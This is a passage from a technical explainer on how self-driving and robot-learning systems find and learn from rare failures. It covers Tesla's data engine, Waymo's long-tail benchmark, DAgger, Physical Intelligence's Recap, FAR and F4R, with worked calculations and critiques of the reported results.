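However, size is only a rough measure of rarity, and driving involves more than detecting vehicles. A filter that removes hidden objects could discard scenes that a driving policy needs. For example, no amount of data will teach a detector to see a child hidden behind a van, but a policy can learn to slow down beside vans. The density score might also miss the towed pickup in Phoenix, because it rates objects one at a time, regardless of their arrangement.

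### What Tesla's engineers say about selection now

Tesla has since replaced its separate detection and planning software with a single network that turns camera images into steering and acceleration. In his October 2025 talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) listed three ways of choosing the network's training data: explicit triggers, small networks that look for particular scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. All three resemble the methods of 2021. In February 2026, he gave a school bus and a fire engine crossing the road as examples of interesting moments.

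Tesla has changed what it trains the network to predict more than how it searches for rare moments. In 2021 the labels gave the positions and speeds of objects, which have correct values whatever the driver does. Much of the new network's training data pairs camera images with the driver's actions, which involve judgement. Elluswamy gives the example of a large puddle that a driver can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on how far ahead the driver can see and whether anyone is coming. He argues that a network can learn such choices from examples more easily than engineers can write rules for them.

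Elluswamy also uses the data engine to build test sets. A random sample of the fleet's driving would be mostly uneventful motorway driving, so Tesla assembles a balanced set of situations instead. He calls this work extremely important but very tedious. A balanced set can reveal weaknesses on rare scenes, but estimating the car's failure rate in ordinary use requires weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

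### Waymo's long-tail driving data set

Waymo's long-tail data set, WOD-E2E, is open to outside researchers. Xu and colleagues drew it from Waymo's driving logs and defined the long tail by 11 categories, including cyclists losing control, aggressive cut-ins and animals on the road. They used automatic labels for objects, maps and movements to write rules for most categories. For one category, "Spotlight", they used Google's Gemini model to search for particular unusual objects.

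The data set contains 4,021 segments, of which 1,505 are for testing. Xu and colleagues give the total length as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would last about 22 hours. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes from 0 to 100. The rarest tenth of the set averaged about 93, and the set as a whole rated well above other driving data sets. These ratings aren't an independent check, because Gemini had helped to find some of the scenes.

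To score a model, Xu and colleagues had trained raters grade three possible paths for the car in each scene. A path starts with 10 points and loses two for each safety, legal or reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency. The model receives a path's grade s if its own path stays close enough, and less if it strays:

score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here d is the model's distance from the graded path divided by the allowed distance, calculated both sideways and lengthwise, with the larger result used. At three seconds ahead, the allowed sideways distance is one metre for a car travelling at 11 metres a second or more. A car 1.2 metres to the side of a path graded 10 therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and never goes below 4.

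In the 2025 challenge, Poutine averaged 7.986, the highest score among the entries with detailed reports. AutoVLA, built on the same family of language model, averaged 7.556. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found that vision-language-action models varied in performance on this benchmark. An average near 8 can still include many scenes that scored below 6, which raters treat as the minimum for a safe path. For example, a model that scored 10 on two thirds of the scenes and the minimum of 4 on the other third would average 8.

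Training on these long-tail scenes raised the score of Waymo's own simple baseline only slightly on an internal test, from 7.14 to 7.22. The score reached 7.30 when the model also received images from more cameras. The test is open-loop, which means that nothing in the scene reacts to the path the model chooses. Xu and colleagues chose an open-loop test because simulating all the cameras realistically takes too much computation.

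### Moments nobody thought to look for

After Karpathy's talk, an audience member asked whether Tesla could generate triggers automatically. Karpathy answered that general triggers would not represent the network's errors correctly, and that a person has to sense that a tunnel entrance, for example, will be difficult. If so, the data engine depends on engineers to imagine which situations will be difficult, even though the most important ones to collect are the hardest to imagine.

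Contradiction triggers partly solve this, because they can catch problems nobody has named, but they work only when two sources differ. If every camera and every network mistakes a towed pickup for one driving by itself, their outputs match and comparing them reveals nothing. Radar gave Tesla evidence that didn't depend on cameras, and cars built without radar can't provide that comparison. A driver's reaction is still independent evidence, but only when the driver notices the problem and acts.

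It is hard to judge how much a search missed from what it found. Xu and colleagues' reviewers checked the 6,888 miles that their software had flagged and kept roughly 2,100. The figure of 0.03% for long-tail driving is therefore correct only if the other 6.38 million miles contained nothing of interest. If reviewers would have kept one in every 1,000 of those, the search missed about 6,400 miles, three times as many as it found. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged driving would give an estimate. Density scores such as Jiang and colleagues' depend less on people imagining rare situations in advance, but they still depend on features the detector has already learned to extract.

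### When the driver is a poor guide

When a shadow network disagrees with the driver, the network may be right, because drivers sometimes brake to read a house number or speed up out of impatience. In a June 2026 talk, also called *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy described some human drivers as dangerous people who do horrible things for no good reason. Even if drivers did something odd only once in every 100 hours, 4.4 million hours of driving a day would produce about 44,000 misleading disagreements.

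Waymo's challenge offers some evidence of how misleading one driver's behaviour can be. Xu and colleagues compared the raters' scores for 19 entries with each entry's average distance from the path the recorded car took, whether a person was driving or the car drove itself. The two measures were only mildly related. WayNet, for example, was among the closest to the recorded paths, but the raters scored it below most other entries. Several paths can be safe in the same scene, so distance from one of them is a poor measure of quality.

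This matters for training as well as for selection. Poutine and AutoVLA both used reinforcement learning, but Poutine was rewarded according to the raters' score and AutoVLA for staying close to the recorded path. Poutine improved noticeably more, which Xu and colleagues attribute mainly to the reward, although the two models also differed in their training data.

In Tesla's 2021 data engine, a disagreement only flagged a clip. A later labelling step established where the objects really were, and people could reject false alarms. These checks help less when the driver's action is itself the training target, because someone then has to decide which drivers to copy.

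Shadow mode also can't show how the network's errors would accumulate, because a human is driving. If the network would have drifted 20 centimetres to the left, the human keeps the car in place and the network starts from a good position again at the next moment. Elluswamy similarly says that a model can look excellent in tests on recorded driving and still drive badly.

### What outsiders can check

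Other researchers can rerun Jiang and colleagues' comparison, because it uses public data, and can enter models in Waymo's challenge. Tesla's evidence is mostly talks. In June 2026 Elluswamy said there were many ways to get interesting data and that he did not want to bore the audience with the details. To judge the data engine, an outsider would need to know how many rare moments it misses, what share of the clips it collects are useful, and how much retraining lowers the failure rate in a given situation.

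Tesla points to overall safety instead. Elluswamy says that over more than 10 billion miles, cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software were twice as safe as cars that people drove manually with active safety features. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety data, acknowledges that drivers choose when to switch the software on, which could distort such comparisons. Tests on fixed routes in six European cities partly address this. But even a fair comparison would measure the whole system, including its sensors, network and human supervision, so it couldn't isolate the contribution of data selection.

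Elluswamy also argues that the network generalises, so the search doesn't have to find every kind of rare event. He says Tesla had no Chinese data when it first released the software in China, and he showed the software reversing along a narrow mountain road to let another car pass. He also showed a car braking for a vehicle that had started to spin but had not yet hit the barrier and bounced back. If such skill is typical, Koopman's calculation about separate kinds of surprise is too pessimistic, but a few striking videos can't show how typical it is.

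Tesla also keeps a database of past failures and replays them in a learned simulator to see whether a newer network does better. In one of these failures, the car passed too close to a person walking a dog at night, and the driver intervened. In the replay, the newer network gave them more room. Such tests can catch regressions, but only on failures that a person or system noticed when they first happened.

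## Learning from human corrections: the robot model π*0.6

When a robot policy is trained to copy demonstrations, its small errors lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered, where larger errors are more likely. For example, a robot that grips a shirt slightly off-centre then has to fold a crooked shirt. One remedy is for a person to correct the robot in the situations its mistakes create.

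### How small copying errors add up

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how much damage this drift can do. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). J is the expected total cost. If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the situations that the expert encounters, then

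J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε. After that mistake, it may be in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, with a loss of up to 1 at each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the extra loss could reach 100. This bound is uninformative because the total loss over 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway.

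Few tasks are that unforgiving, but the damage can still be large. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each output depends on the one before. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps for a program that was wrong 1% of the time in training.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations. This policy then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process. In early rounds the expert can control some of the steps, because a poor policy wanders into situations that a better one would never reach.

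Now let ε be the share of disagreements in the situations that the policy itself reaches. The bound becomes

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 100.

This advantage disappears when mistakes are irreversible. If a robot smashes the only cup at the first step, even an expert can't finish the task, so u is about as large as T and the bound returns to 100. The two values of ε are also error rates in different situations. A policy that errs 1% of the time in the expert's situations will probably err more often in its own, and lowering that second rate may take many rounds of labelling.

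### Taking over only when needed

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. A person supplied the steering for a racing game, and a planning program supplied the moves for Super Mario. Labelling is harder on a real robot. A robot arm may receive 50 commands a second for each joint, and a person watching a recording can't easily tell what every command should have been.

In human-gated DAgger, a variant from 2019, a person watches the policy run, takes control when it goes wrong and hands control back afterwards. The recorded intervention becomes training data. This data still covers situations caused by the policy's own mistakes, but the person labels only the moments after deciding to step in. The DAgger bound assumes a label for every situation the policy reaches, so it doesn't directly apply.

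Human-gated DAgger is one part of Recap, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) introduced Recap in *π\*0.6* because they doubted that corrections would be enough. Taking over disrupts the robot's work, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections do little to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed. Recap therefore also learns from attempts in which nobody intervened.

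### How Recap works

Recap starts with a vision-language-action model and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Engineers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task and then run this loop one or more times:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person ready to take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. The new attempts and corrections join the demonstrations in a single pool.
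3. A second network, called the value function, trains on the pool to predict how far the robot is from success at each moment.
4. A program uses these predictions to mark each short chunk of actions as positive or negative.
5. The policy trains on the whole pool, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input.
6. When the robot next works, its policy receives the positive mark every time.

The value function learns from a simple reward. Each step before the end earns −1, the end of a successful attempt earns 0, and the end of a failed one earns a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the rewards from any moment onwards therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. V(o) is the predicted sum from the situation o. The advantage of the actions at time t compares the prediction with what happened over the next N = 50 steps:

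Aₜ = rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ), with n = N

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps at one moment and 900 more steps 50 steps later. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer, so the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50. If the robot crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,100 steps, the advantage is −50 − 1,100 + 1,000 = −150. (The real system rescales values to lie between −1 and 0.)

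The advantage helps to locate a mistake that causes trouble only later. Physical Intelligence's web page about the method, *π\*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle and then struggles to insert it. The mistake is in the grasp, so a good value function's estimate drops there, well before the attempt fails.

A chunk gets a positive mark if its advantage exceeds a threshold c:

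Iₜ = positive if Aₜ > c, and negative otherwise

Engineers set c separately for each task, so a positive mark doesn't simply mean "better than expected". They usually choose c so that about 40% of the data from the robot's new attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they raised c until only about 10% counted.

Recap skips this test for human corrections and marks them all positive, whatever the value function predicts. This is reasonable if experts always correct well, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 conference version of their paper that people can't guarantee that they'll choose the best action.

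The policy then learns by minimising

−log π(a | o, L) − α log π(a | I, o, L)

where a is the recorded action, L is the instruction and α weights the second term. The first term trains the policy to predict actions without the mark, and the second trains it to predict them with the mark. In practice, engineers get the same effect by hiding the mark from the network 30% of the time.

Bayes' rule shows why the positive mark improves behaviour:

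π(a | positive, o) = π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o) / P(positive | o)

In a hypothetical example, the robot grasped the filter holder from the left in 80% of its recorded attempts and from the right in 20%. Grasps from the left earned a positive mark 10% of the time, and grasps from the right 70%. Of the positive grasps, 64% were from the right, so a policy given the positive mark as input grasps from the right 64% of the time instead of 20%.

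If no recorded attempt grasped the holder from above, π(a | o) is close to zero for that action and the mark can do little to raise it. New behaviour has to come from random variation in the policy or from a person. A robot that always fails in some situation has no good actions of its own to select, which is the strongest reason to keep human corrections in the pool.

Each round retrains both networks from their pre-trained versions instead of continuing from the last round, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift. A round took between 20 and 520 hours of computing on an H100 chip, with an average of roughly 200.

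### What the robot learned

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on a pair of fixed arms with three cameras. The table shows how much new experience they collected for each task.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts by the robot alone | Attempts with human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round | None |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 |
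| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 600 per round | 360 per round |

The π*0.6 paper compares the final policies with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. On the espresso and varied laundry tasks, throughput (successful completions per hour) more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. If the failure rate fell from 20% to 10%, for example, the success rate would rise only from 80% to 90%, so a doubling of throughput would have to come mostly from faster work.

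The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry. For that task, Amin and colleagues trained on 11 kinds of garment but measured success on button-up shirts, which are among the hardest to fold.

On T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised success above 90% and the second mainly increased speed. Together they raised throughput by 50%. On boxes, throughput fell after the first round and then improved twofold in the second. Most of the remaining box failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

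According to the paper, the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Physical Intelligence describes an espresso run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours, and a run of 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the system can work for long periods, but measuring its reliability requires counts of its mistakes.

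### How much the corrections contributed

The experiments don't isolate the value of human corrections very well. Throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by half without any corrections, which were hard to give because the robot had become nearly as fast as the person. A version trained without the robot's own attempts did worse on that task, but if the task had no corrections, this comparison mostly shows that the robot's attempts add something to demonstrations. Amin and colleagues report that the relative usefulness of the two kinds of data depends on the task and that using both generally works best.

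The way Recap uses the data also matters. Amin and colleagues gave the same T-shirt data to two established reinforcement learning methods. One gives more weight to actions with a high advantage, and the other, PPO, adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward in small steps. Both had much lower throughput than Recap and barely improved on the model trained with demonstrations. With the weighting method, the robot succeeded fairly often but was slow. That method also makes little use of poor attempts, whereas Recap trains on all of them.

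The experiment closest to repairing an edge case involved a single orange T-shirt. Amin and colleagues laid it flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and counted an attempt as successful only if the collar was centred and facing upwards at the end. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text of the 2025 version, this improvement came from the robot's own attempts alone, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the robot improved without human help.

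In either case, the researchers could recreate the problem whenever they liked. If the shirt had landed in that position only once in 1,000 ordinary attempts, one robot would have needed more than seven years to collect 1,200 examples, with each attempt lasting the full 200 seconds allowed.

A problem that occurs once in 1,000 attempts had a 43% chance of never appearing in the espresso robot's 843 new attempts, so Recap's results are evidence about common failures. Amin and colleagues also tested each policy in the setting where they had collected its data, so the main results provide little evidence of how well a correction would work in a different kitchen or factory.

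### Learning from a failed attempt within seconds

People can't stand beside every robot, and a robot that simply tries again often repeats its mistake. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *FAR*, developed a method that changes the policy between attempts without human corrections. After a failure, the arm returns to its starting position, but the objects stay where they are. A value function then looks for the actions that did the damage by measuring how the predicted value changed over each chunk of H = 8 actions:

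ΔVₜ = V(sₜ₊ₕ) − V(sₜ), with h = H

The 10% of chunks with the worst changes become negative examples. For each one, the policy proposes 64 alternatives. The program discards those that are too similar to the failed chunk or too far from it, and keeps the eight that a second value network rates highest. It then trains the policy to prefer these positive examples:

loss = −log σ(β[ℓ(a⁻) − ℓ(a⁺)])

Here a⁻ is the failed chunk and a⁺ is an alternative. ℓ is the error the policy makes when it reconstructs a chunk from a noisy copy, and a lower error means the policy is more likely to produce that chunk. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Ten training steps take about 1.5 to 3 seconds on one graphics card. The program also adds small random changes to the robot's movements on the next attempt so that the robot explores a little.

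Hao and colleagues tested this on nine simulated tasks, allowing up to five attempts. The table gives average success rates.

| Method | ManiSkill and RoboSuite (six tasks) | RoboMimic (three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Repeated attempts, same policy | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Repeated attempts with FAR | 63.4% | 70.9% |

FAR's average gain over a single attempt is 17.6 percentage points across the two groups. Plain retrying accounts for about 12.4 of those points, so learning from the failure and exploring add about five. On a real arm, the average gain was 11.7 points across three tasks: closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and pouring from a teapot. That is seven more successes in 60 trials, 20 per task.

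Training the policy only to avoid its failed actions worked worse than plain retrying. On a subset of the simulated tasks, plain retrying succeeded 68.3% of the time, FAR 74.9%, and FAR without positive examples 61.3%. On opening a door, success fell from 80.7% with plain retrying to 44.0% with FAR without positive examples. A program that only discourages the actions that preceded an alarm could therefore make a policy worse even when every alarm is correct.

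Judging actions during an attempt instead of afterwards also backfired. A version that reacted as soon as the predicted value dropped succeeded 56.2% of the time on the same subset. The robot kept returning to positions it had already visited and made no further progress.

When a retry succeeds, Hao and colleagues add the recovery to the training data. Actions with a higher advantage get more weight, and failed attempts train only the value networks. In simulation, policies improved faster this way than with plain retries, for the same number of scene resets. Like human corrections, the recoveries show how to escape situations that the original demonstrations hardly covered.

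FAR still needs each attempt to be judged a success or failure. The program checked this automatically in simulation, and a person judged it on the real arm. FAR also works only if the task is still possible after a failure. A robot can try again after missing a lid but not after breaking the teapot, and a driverless car can't undo a collision and try again. Hao and colleagues add that exploring during recovery needs to become safer.

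### The dispute over deployment data

The essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that most of the experience robots gain at work, which companies hope to use to improve later versions, is worth less than people think. Useful work typically requires a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or higher, and the easiest way to reach it is to restrict the task. A robot that packs the same boxes at the same table rarely encounters anything new.

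Failures also become rarer as the policy improves, which slows further progress. In the essay's example, a Xiaomi robot that inserts nuts took about four months to raise its success rate from 90.2% to 98%.

The essay also argues that a deployed robot never fully explores a failure. A person who rescues a badly gripped cup shows one way out of one position, but the policy may also need examples with the cup tilted further, closer to the table edge or half full. The essay counts 18 numbers for the position of a two-armed mobile robot and six more for each object. With five objects and only ten possible values per number, that gives 10⁴⁸ arrangements. Very few of them matter, so this figure overstates the difficulty, but it explains why waiting for useful examples is slow. A data-collection team can instead vary the failure deliberately.

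The essay makes an exception for homes, which provide a steady stream of new situations. Its examples are Weave Robotics and 1X, whose staff can control a robot remotely when it gets stuck, though the essay calls this an excruciating way to collect the right data. It also says self-driving can make good use of endless data on one task because that task is so valuable.

Physical Intelligence's partners, however, report improvements from adding their own data. Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), adding Weave's data to the model's pre-training reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load. Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, found that adding its own data increased the number of items packed per hour. One of its robots worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people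 stepping in remotely when needed.

These are the companies' own figures, and each company measured the benefit on the job that had supplied the data. They show that deployment data can make a robot better at its existing work, which the essay largely accepts for a task as varied as laundry, but not that a laundry robot's data helps with unrelated tasks. To settle that part of the dispute, someone would have to train one model on data from deployed robots and another on the same amount of data from people deliberately staging new situations, then compare them on tasks that neither had practised.

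The essay's argument is stronger for rare failures. Weave's missed grasps happen many times in a load of laundry, so ordinary work produces plenty of examples. If a robot fails once in 10,000 attempts, its supervisor has only one chance in all those attempts to correct it, and may be looking elsewhere when it happens.

### Failures nobody was watching

Physical Intelligence says that corrections work well for obvious mistakes but depend on the person recognising when to step in. For example, a person may see nothing wrong with how the robot grasps the filter holder and take over only when the holder won't fit. The recorded correction then shows how to recover from a bad grasp, but the robot still has to learn the better grasp from another source. Failure detectors can call for help when nobody is watching, but they also miss some failures.

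If an attempt rescued by a person counts as a success, the value function may learn that the situation just before the rescue usually ends well. It would then be less likely to mark the mistaken actions that led there as negative. Attempts without help avoid this problem, which is another reason to collect them alongside attempts with help.

Recap can learn from a failure even if nobody intervened, as long as someone labels the attempt correctly afterwards. In the experiments, people judged each attempt against several criteria, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box. An attempt whose only defect falls outside those criteria goes into the data pool as a success. The collar test worked because its rule required the collar to face upwards. Without that requirement, a shirt folded with the collar facing down would count as a success, and Recap could train the robot to fold it that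 way faster.

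## Rebuilding real failures in simulation: F4R

A human correction covers only one version of a failure, and other versions of a rare failure may take a long time to appear. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the scene of a real failure in a simulator, varies it to create other versions and trains the policy there.

One of their tasks is to put a block in a small drawer and push the drawer shut. The policy is π0.5, an older vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, further trained on demonstrations of the task. With the drawer at a familiar angle, the robot arm succeeded in 14 of 20 trials. With the drawer turned further than in the demonstrations, it failed in all 20. Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned movements for particular angles rather than how a drawer slides.

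### Finding the earliest mistake

The mistake that ruins an attempt may come well before the end, as with the badly gripped espresso filter holder, so F4R looks for the earliest visible mistake.

A program compares every third frame from two cameras, one fixed and one on the robot's wrist, and selects up to ten moments when the picture changes most. For each moment, it arranges the surrounding frames in order on a single sheet. GPT-5.5, a vision-language model from OpenAI, examines the sheets and then re-examines the earliest one that shows a mistake. It identifies the frame where the trouble began, the object, the stage of the task and the type of failure. It also attributes the failure to between one and three conditions of the scene, such as an object's position, friction, lighting or the camera's viewpoint.

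To test the diagnosis, people labelled the stage and cause of failure in 80 rollouts from eight tasks. GPT-5.5 got both right in 69 of them (86%) at the first attempt and in five more at the second. Of the remaining six, four involved a slightly shifted camera and two a change in lighting, which are hard to spot because they slightly alter the whole picture without causing a distinct event. On ViFailback, a public set of robot failures, the best of several models named the right cause only 65% of the time.

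The diagnosis determines what the robot practises. If GPT-5.5 wrongly attributed the drawer failure to lighting, the robot would practise under many kinds of light with the drawer always at the same angle. To check the diagnosis, F4R runs the unimproved policy in the rebuilt scenes. If the policy succeeds more than 70% of the time, F4R rejects the diagnosis and repeats the diagnosis and rebuilding. After three rejections, F4R varies everything instead.

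This check is lenient. The original policy succeeded in only 62.5% of real trials under ordinary conditions, so it could easily fail in a rebuilt scene that missed the difficulty altogether, and the scene would pass. The check also wouldn't catch the mistake about the lighting. The policy would still fail because the rebuilt drawer would stand at the awkward angle, and F4R would accept the wrong diagnosis.

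### Rebuilding the scene

A person first films the workbench with a phone for three to five minutes. Software turns the video into a Gaussian splat, a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The splat provides realistic pictures, while a physics simulator calculates how solid copies of the robot and the objects move and collide.

To copy an object into simulation, the arm moves its wrist camera around it and records colour and depth. Software combines these views into a closed three-dimensional shape and adds a surface texture. For something like a drawer, an AI model also works out which part moves and along which line. Copying the bench takes 25 to 30 minutes and has to be repeated only if the bench changes. Each new object takes another five to ten minutes.

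All this requires the objects to be available after the failure, so it works for a drawer that stays on the bench but not for the tow truck in Phoenix, which drove away.

### Varying only what went wrong

A single rebuilt scene would teach the policy about a single drawer angle. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying a simulator's settings at random so that the policy doesn't depend on any one of them. Broad domain randomisation varies many settings across the whole range that the task allows. F4R varies the settings blamed for the failure, keeps them near their recorded values, and holds the rest fixed or nearly fixed. For failure i, it draws

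ξ ~ pᵢ(ξ | ξᵢ, Fᵢ)

Here ξ is a full list of simulator settings, ξᵢ is the list recovered from the real failure, and Fᵢ is the diagnosis, which decides what varies and how far. Combining all N rebuilt failures gives the failure-centred distribution, from which all the training scenes come:

p_F(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(M | M̂ᵢ, Fᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, N

M is a simulated scene and M̂ᵢ is the rebuilt scene of failure i. If the drawer was at 45 degrees, for example, F4R might sample angles between 35 and 55 degrees and keep the lighting the same. It discards any scene in which objects overlap or the arm can't reach them.

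If broad randomisation drew the angle evenly from −60 to 60 degrees, only one scene in six would fall between 35 and 55. If the failure depended on three such settings at once, only one in 216 would come close to it. However, F4R's narrow range would leave out drawers turned 45 degrees the other way unless one of them had also caused a recorded failure. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest mixing in some broad randomisation.

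The formula gives every recorded failure the same weight. If the drawer problem is recorded ten times, it therefore gets ten times as much practice as a rarer problem recorded once, even if the rarer one is more dangerous.

### Training in two stages

F4R makes new demonstrations by adapting old ones. A program called MimicGen cuts successful real rollouts into segments and ties each segment to an object. If the arm closed the drawer by pushing straight at its front, the program keeps that push fixed relative to the drawer, so turning the drawer by 45 degrees turns the push as well. F4R then tests the adapted movement in simulation. For the drawer task, 26 real successes led to 620 simulated attempts, of which 421 worked and 380 went into the training set. Another program generated new grasps where the old rollouts had too few.

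The first stage of training is imitation learning on both kinds of demonstration:

L₁(θ) = L(θ; D_real) + λ L(θ; D_sim)

L measures how far the actions of the policy with parameters θ are from the demonstrated actions. D_real is the original set of real demonstrations, D_sim is the adapted set, and λ sets the weight of the simulated data.

The second stage adds reinforcement learning with PPO in 256 simulated scenes at a time. The reward depends only on whether the arm completes the task. The loss is

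L₂(θ) = L_PPO(θ; p_F) + β L(θ; D_real)

with β = 0.1. Suppose a change to the policy would lower the PPO loss by 0.02 but raise the imitation loss on real data by 0.3. The total would rise by 0.01, so training would resist the change.

Both losses keep a term for the original real data for two reasons. The failure-centred distribution contains only scenes close to failures, so training on it alone risks catastrophic forgetting. Simulated images and contacts also differ from real ones, so a policy trained only on them could learn to rely on details that exist only in the simulator.

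Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of two-stage training in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*. Their policy picked up an object and placed it in a bowl in 81.3% of real trials, compared with 6.3% when they left real data out of both stages.

### Results on the real arm

Yu and colleagues tested F4R on four tasks: putting fruit in a basket, placing a cup on a coaster, stacking bowls and putting a block in a drawer. Each task had 20 trials in ordinary conditions, with objects turned up to 30 degrees from their usual orientation, and 20 in failure conditions, with objects turned 30 to 60 degrees. They tested every method from the same starting positions, and the person who judged the videos didn't know which method each one showed.

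The researchers compared F4R with two alternatives. In the first, people diagnosed the failures themselves and spent an hour per task collecting real demonstrations in the failure conditions, which produced 35 demonstrations for the drawer task. The second was Shi and colleagues' method with broad domain randomisation. It used the same simulated objects, training settings and number of rollouts as F4R, so only the choice of scenes differed.

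| Method | Ordinary conditions, four tasks | Failure conditions, four tasks | Failure conditions, drawer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.25% | 0 of 20 |
| One hour of targeted real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% | 12 of 20 |
| Broad domain randomisation | 87.5% | 77.5% | 16 of 20 |
| F4R | 93.75% | 90% | 17 of 20 |

On the drawer task, F4R succeeded in one more trial than broad randomisation. Practising in simulation clearly helped with the turned drawer, but focusing that practice on the diagnosed failure made little visible difference. Across all four tasks, F4R succeeded in ten more of the 80 trials than broad randomisation. Half of that lead came from the cup, which F4R placed correctly in 19 trials and broad randomisation in 14.

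Twenty trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% Wilson interval for 17 successes in 20 runs from 64% to 95%, which overlaps with the interval of 39% to 78% for the 12 successes after real demonstrations. Pooling the four tasks reduces the uncertainty. F4R succeeded in 72 of 80 failure trials and broad randomisation in 62, a difference of 12.5 percentage points with a 95% interval from about 1 to 24. Targeting probably helps, but the benefit could be very small or about twice what the experiment found. These intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, because all the experiments used a single random seed.

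The comparison with real demonstrations depends on how much time each method gets. Yu and colleagues allowed an hour of preparation per method, which for F4R covered rebuilding the scene and ten minutes of collecting simulated data. Training took another 10 to 14 hours for F4R. For the bowls, the reinforcement learning stage alone used roughly 430 hours of simulated robot time. A person who spent several more hours demonstrating might have closed the gap. But once F4R has copied the bench and objects, the next repair needs only ten minutes of data collection before training.

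F4R also raised the success rate on the fruit task from 55% to 90% with altered lighting, from 65% to 100% with a new background, and from 25% to 70% with distracting objects on the table.

### Repeating the loop

Yu and colleagues ran the whole loop three times on two of the tasks, each time rebuilding the failures that remained. Success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. The fruit task went from 40% to 100% in the first round and stayed there. If these rates come from 20 trials, like the other real-world results, the second round added only two successes at stacking bowls and the third added one. A perfect score in 20 trials is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

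The robot fails less often after each round, which leaves fewer failures to rebuild. In 20 trials, it fails four times at an 80% success rate and once at 95%. However, F4R can turn a single recording into hundreds of practice scenes.

In a separate two-round test, success with the cup fell from 60% to 50% after the first round, then rose to 90% after the second. Yu and colleagues say that a single targeted update may expose or introduce other failures. With so few trials, the drop may also be due to chance. Either way, the results after one round gave no evidence that the policy had improved with cups.

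### Which parts of the training mattered

Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the training one at a time and repeated the real-world tests.

| Version | Ordinary conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Full F4R | 93.75% | 90% |
| Without real data in either stage | 85% | 86.25% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 90% | 83.75% |
| Without simulated demonstrations | 76.25% | 32.5% |

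Without real data, the policy succeeded in seven fewer of the 80 ordinary trials and three fewer of the 80 failure trials. This fits the idea that the real data mainly helps the policy keep old skills, though the difference between seven and three is too small to prove it.

The loss is also far smaller than in Shi and colleagues' study, where success fell almost to zero. Their simulator looked only roughly like the real bench, whereas F4R's images come from a scan of the real bench. F4R's policy also seems to have learned from the real demonstrations before the repair began, while Shi and colleagues started with a model that had never trained on the task. The F4R result therefore doesn't show that a robot can be trained from the start without real data.

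Most of the improvement came from the simulated demonstrations, which on their own raised success in failure conditions from 26.25% to 83.75%. Reinforcement learning added another 6.25 points, but without the demonstrations it reached only 32.5%. A policy that never closes a turned drawer gets no reward to learn from. Even if it succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than a quarter of the batches of 256 attempts would contain any success. Shi and colleagues similarly found that without simulated demonstrations, their policy had learned almost nothing after three million steps of practice.

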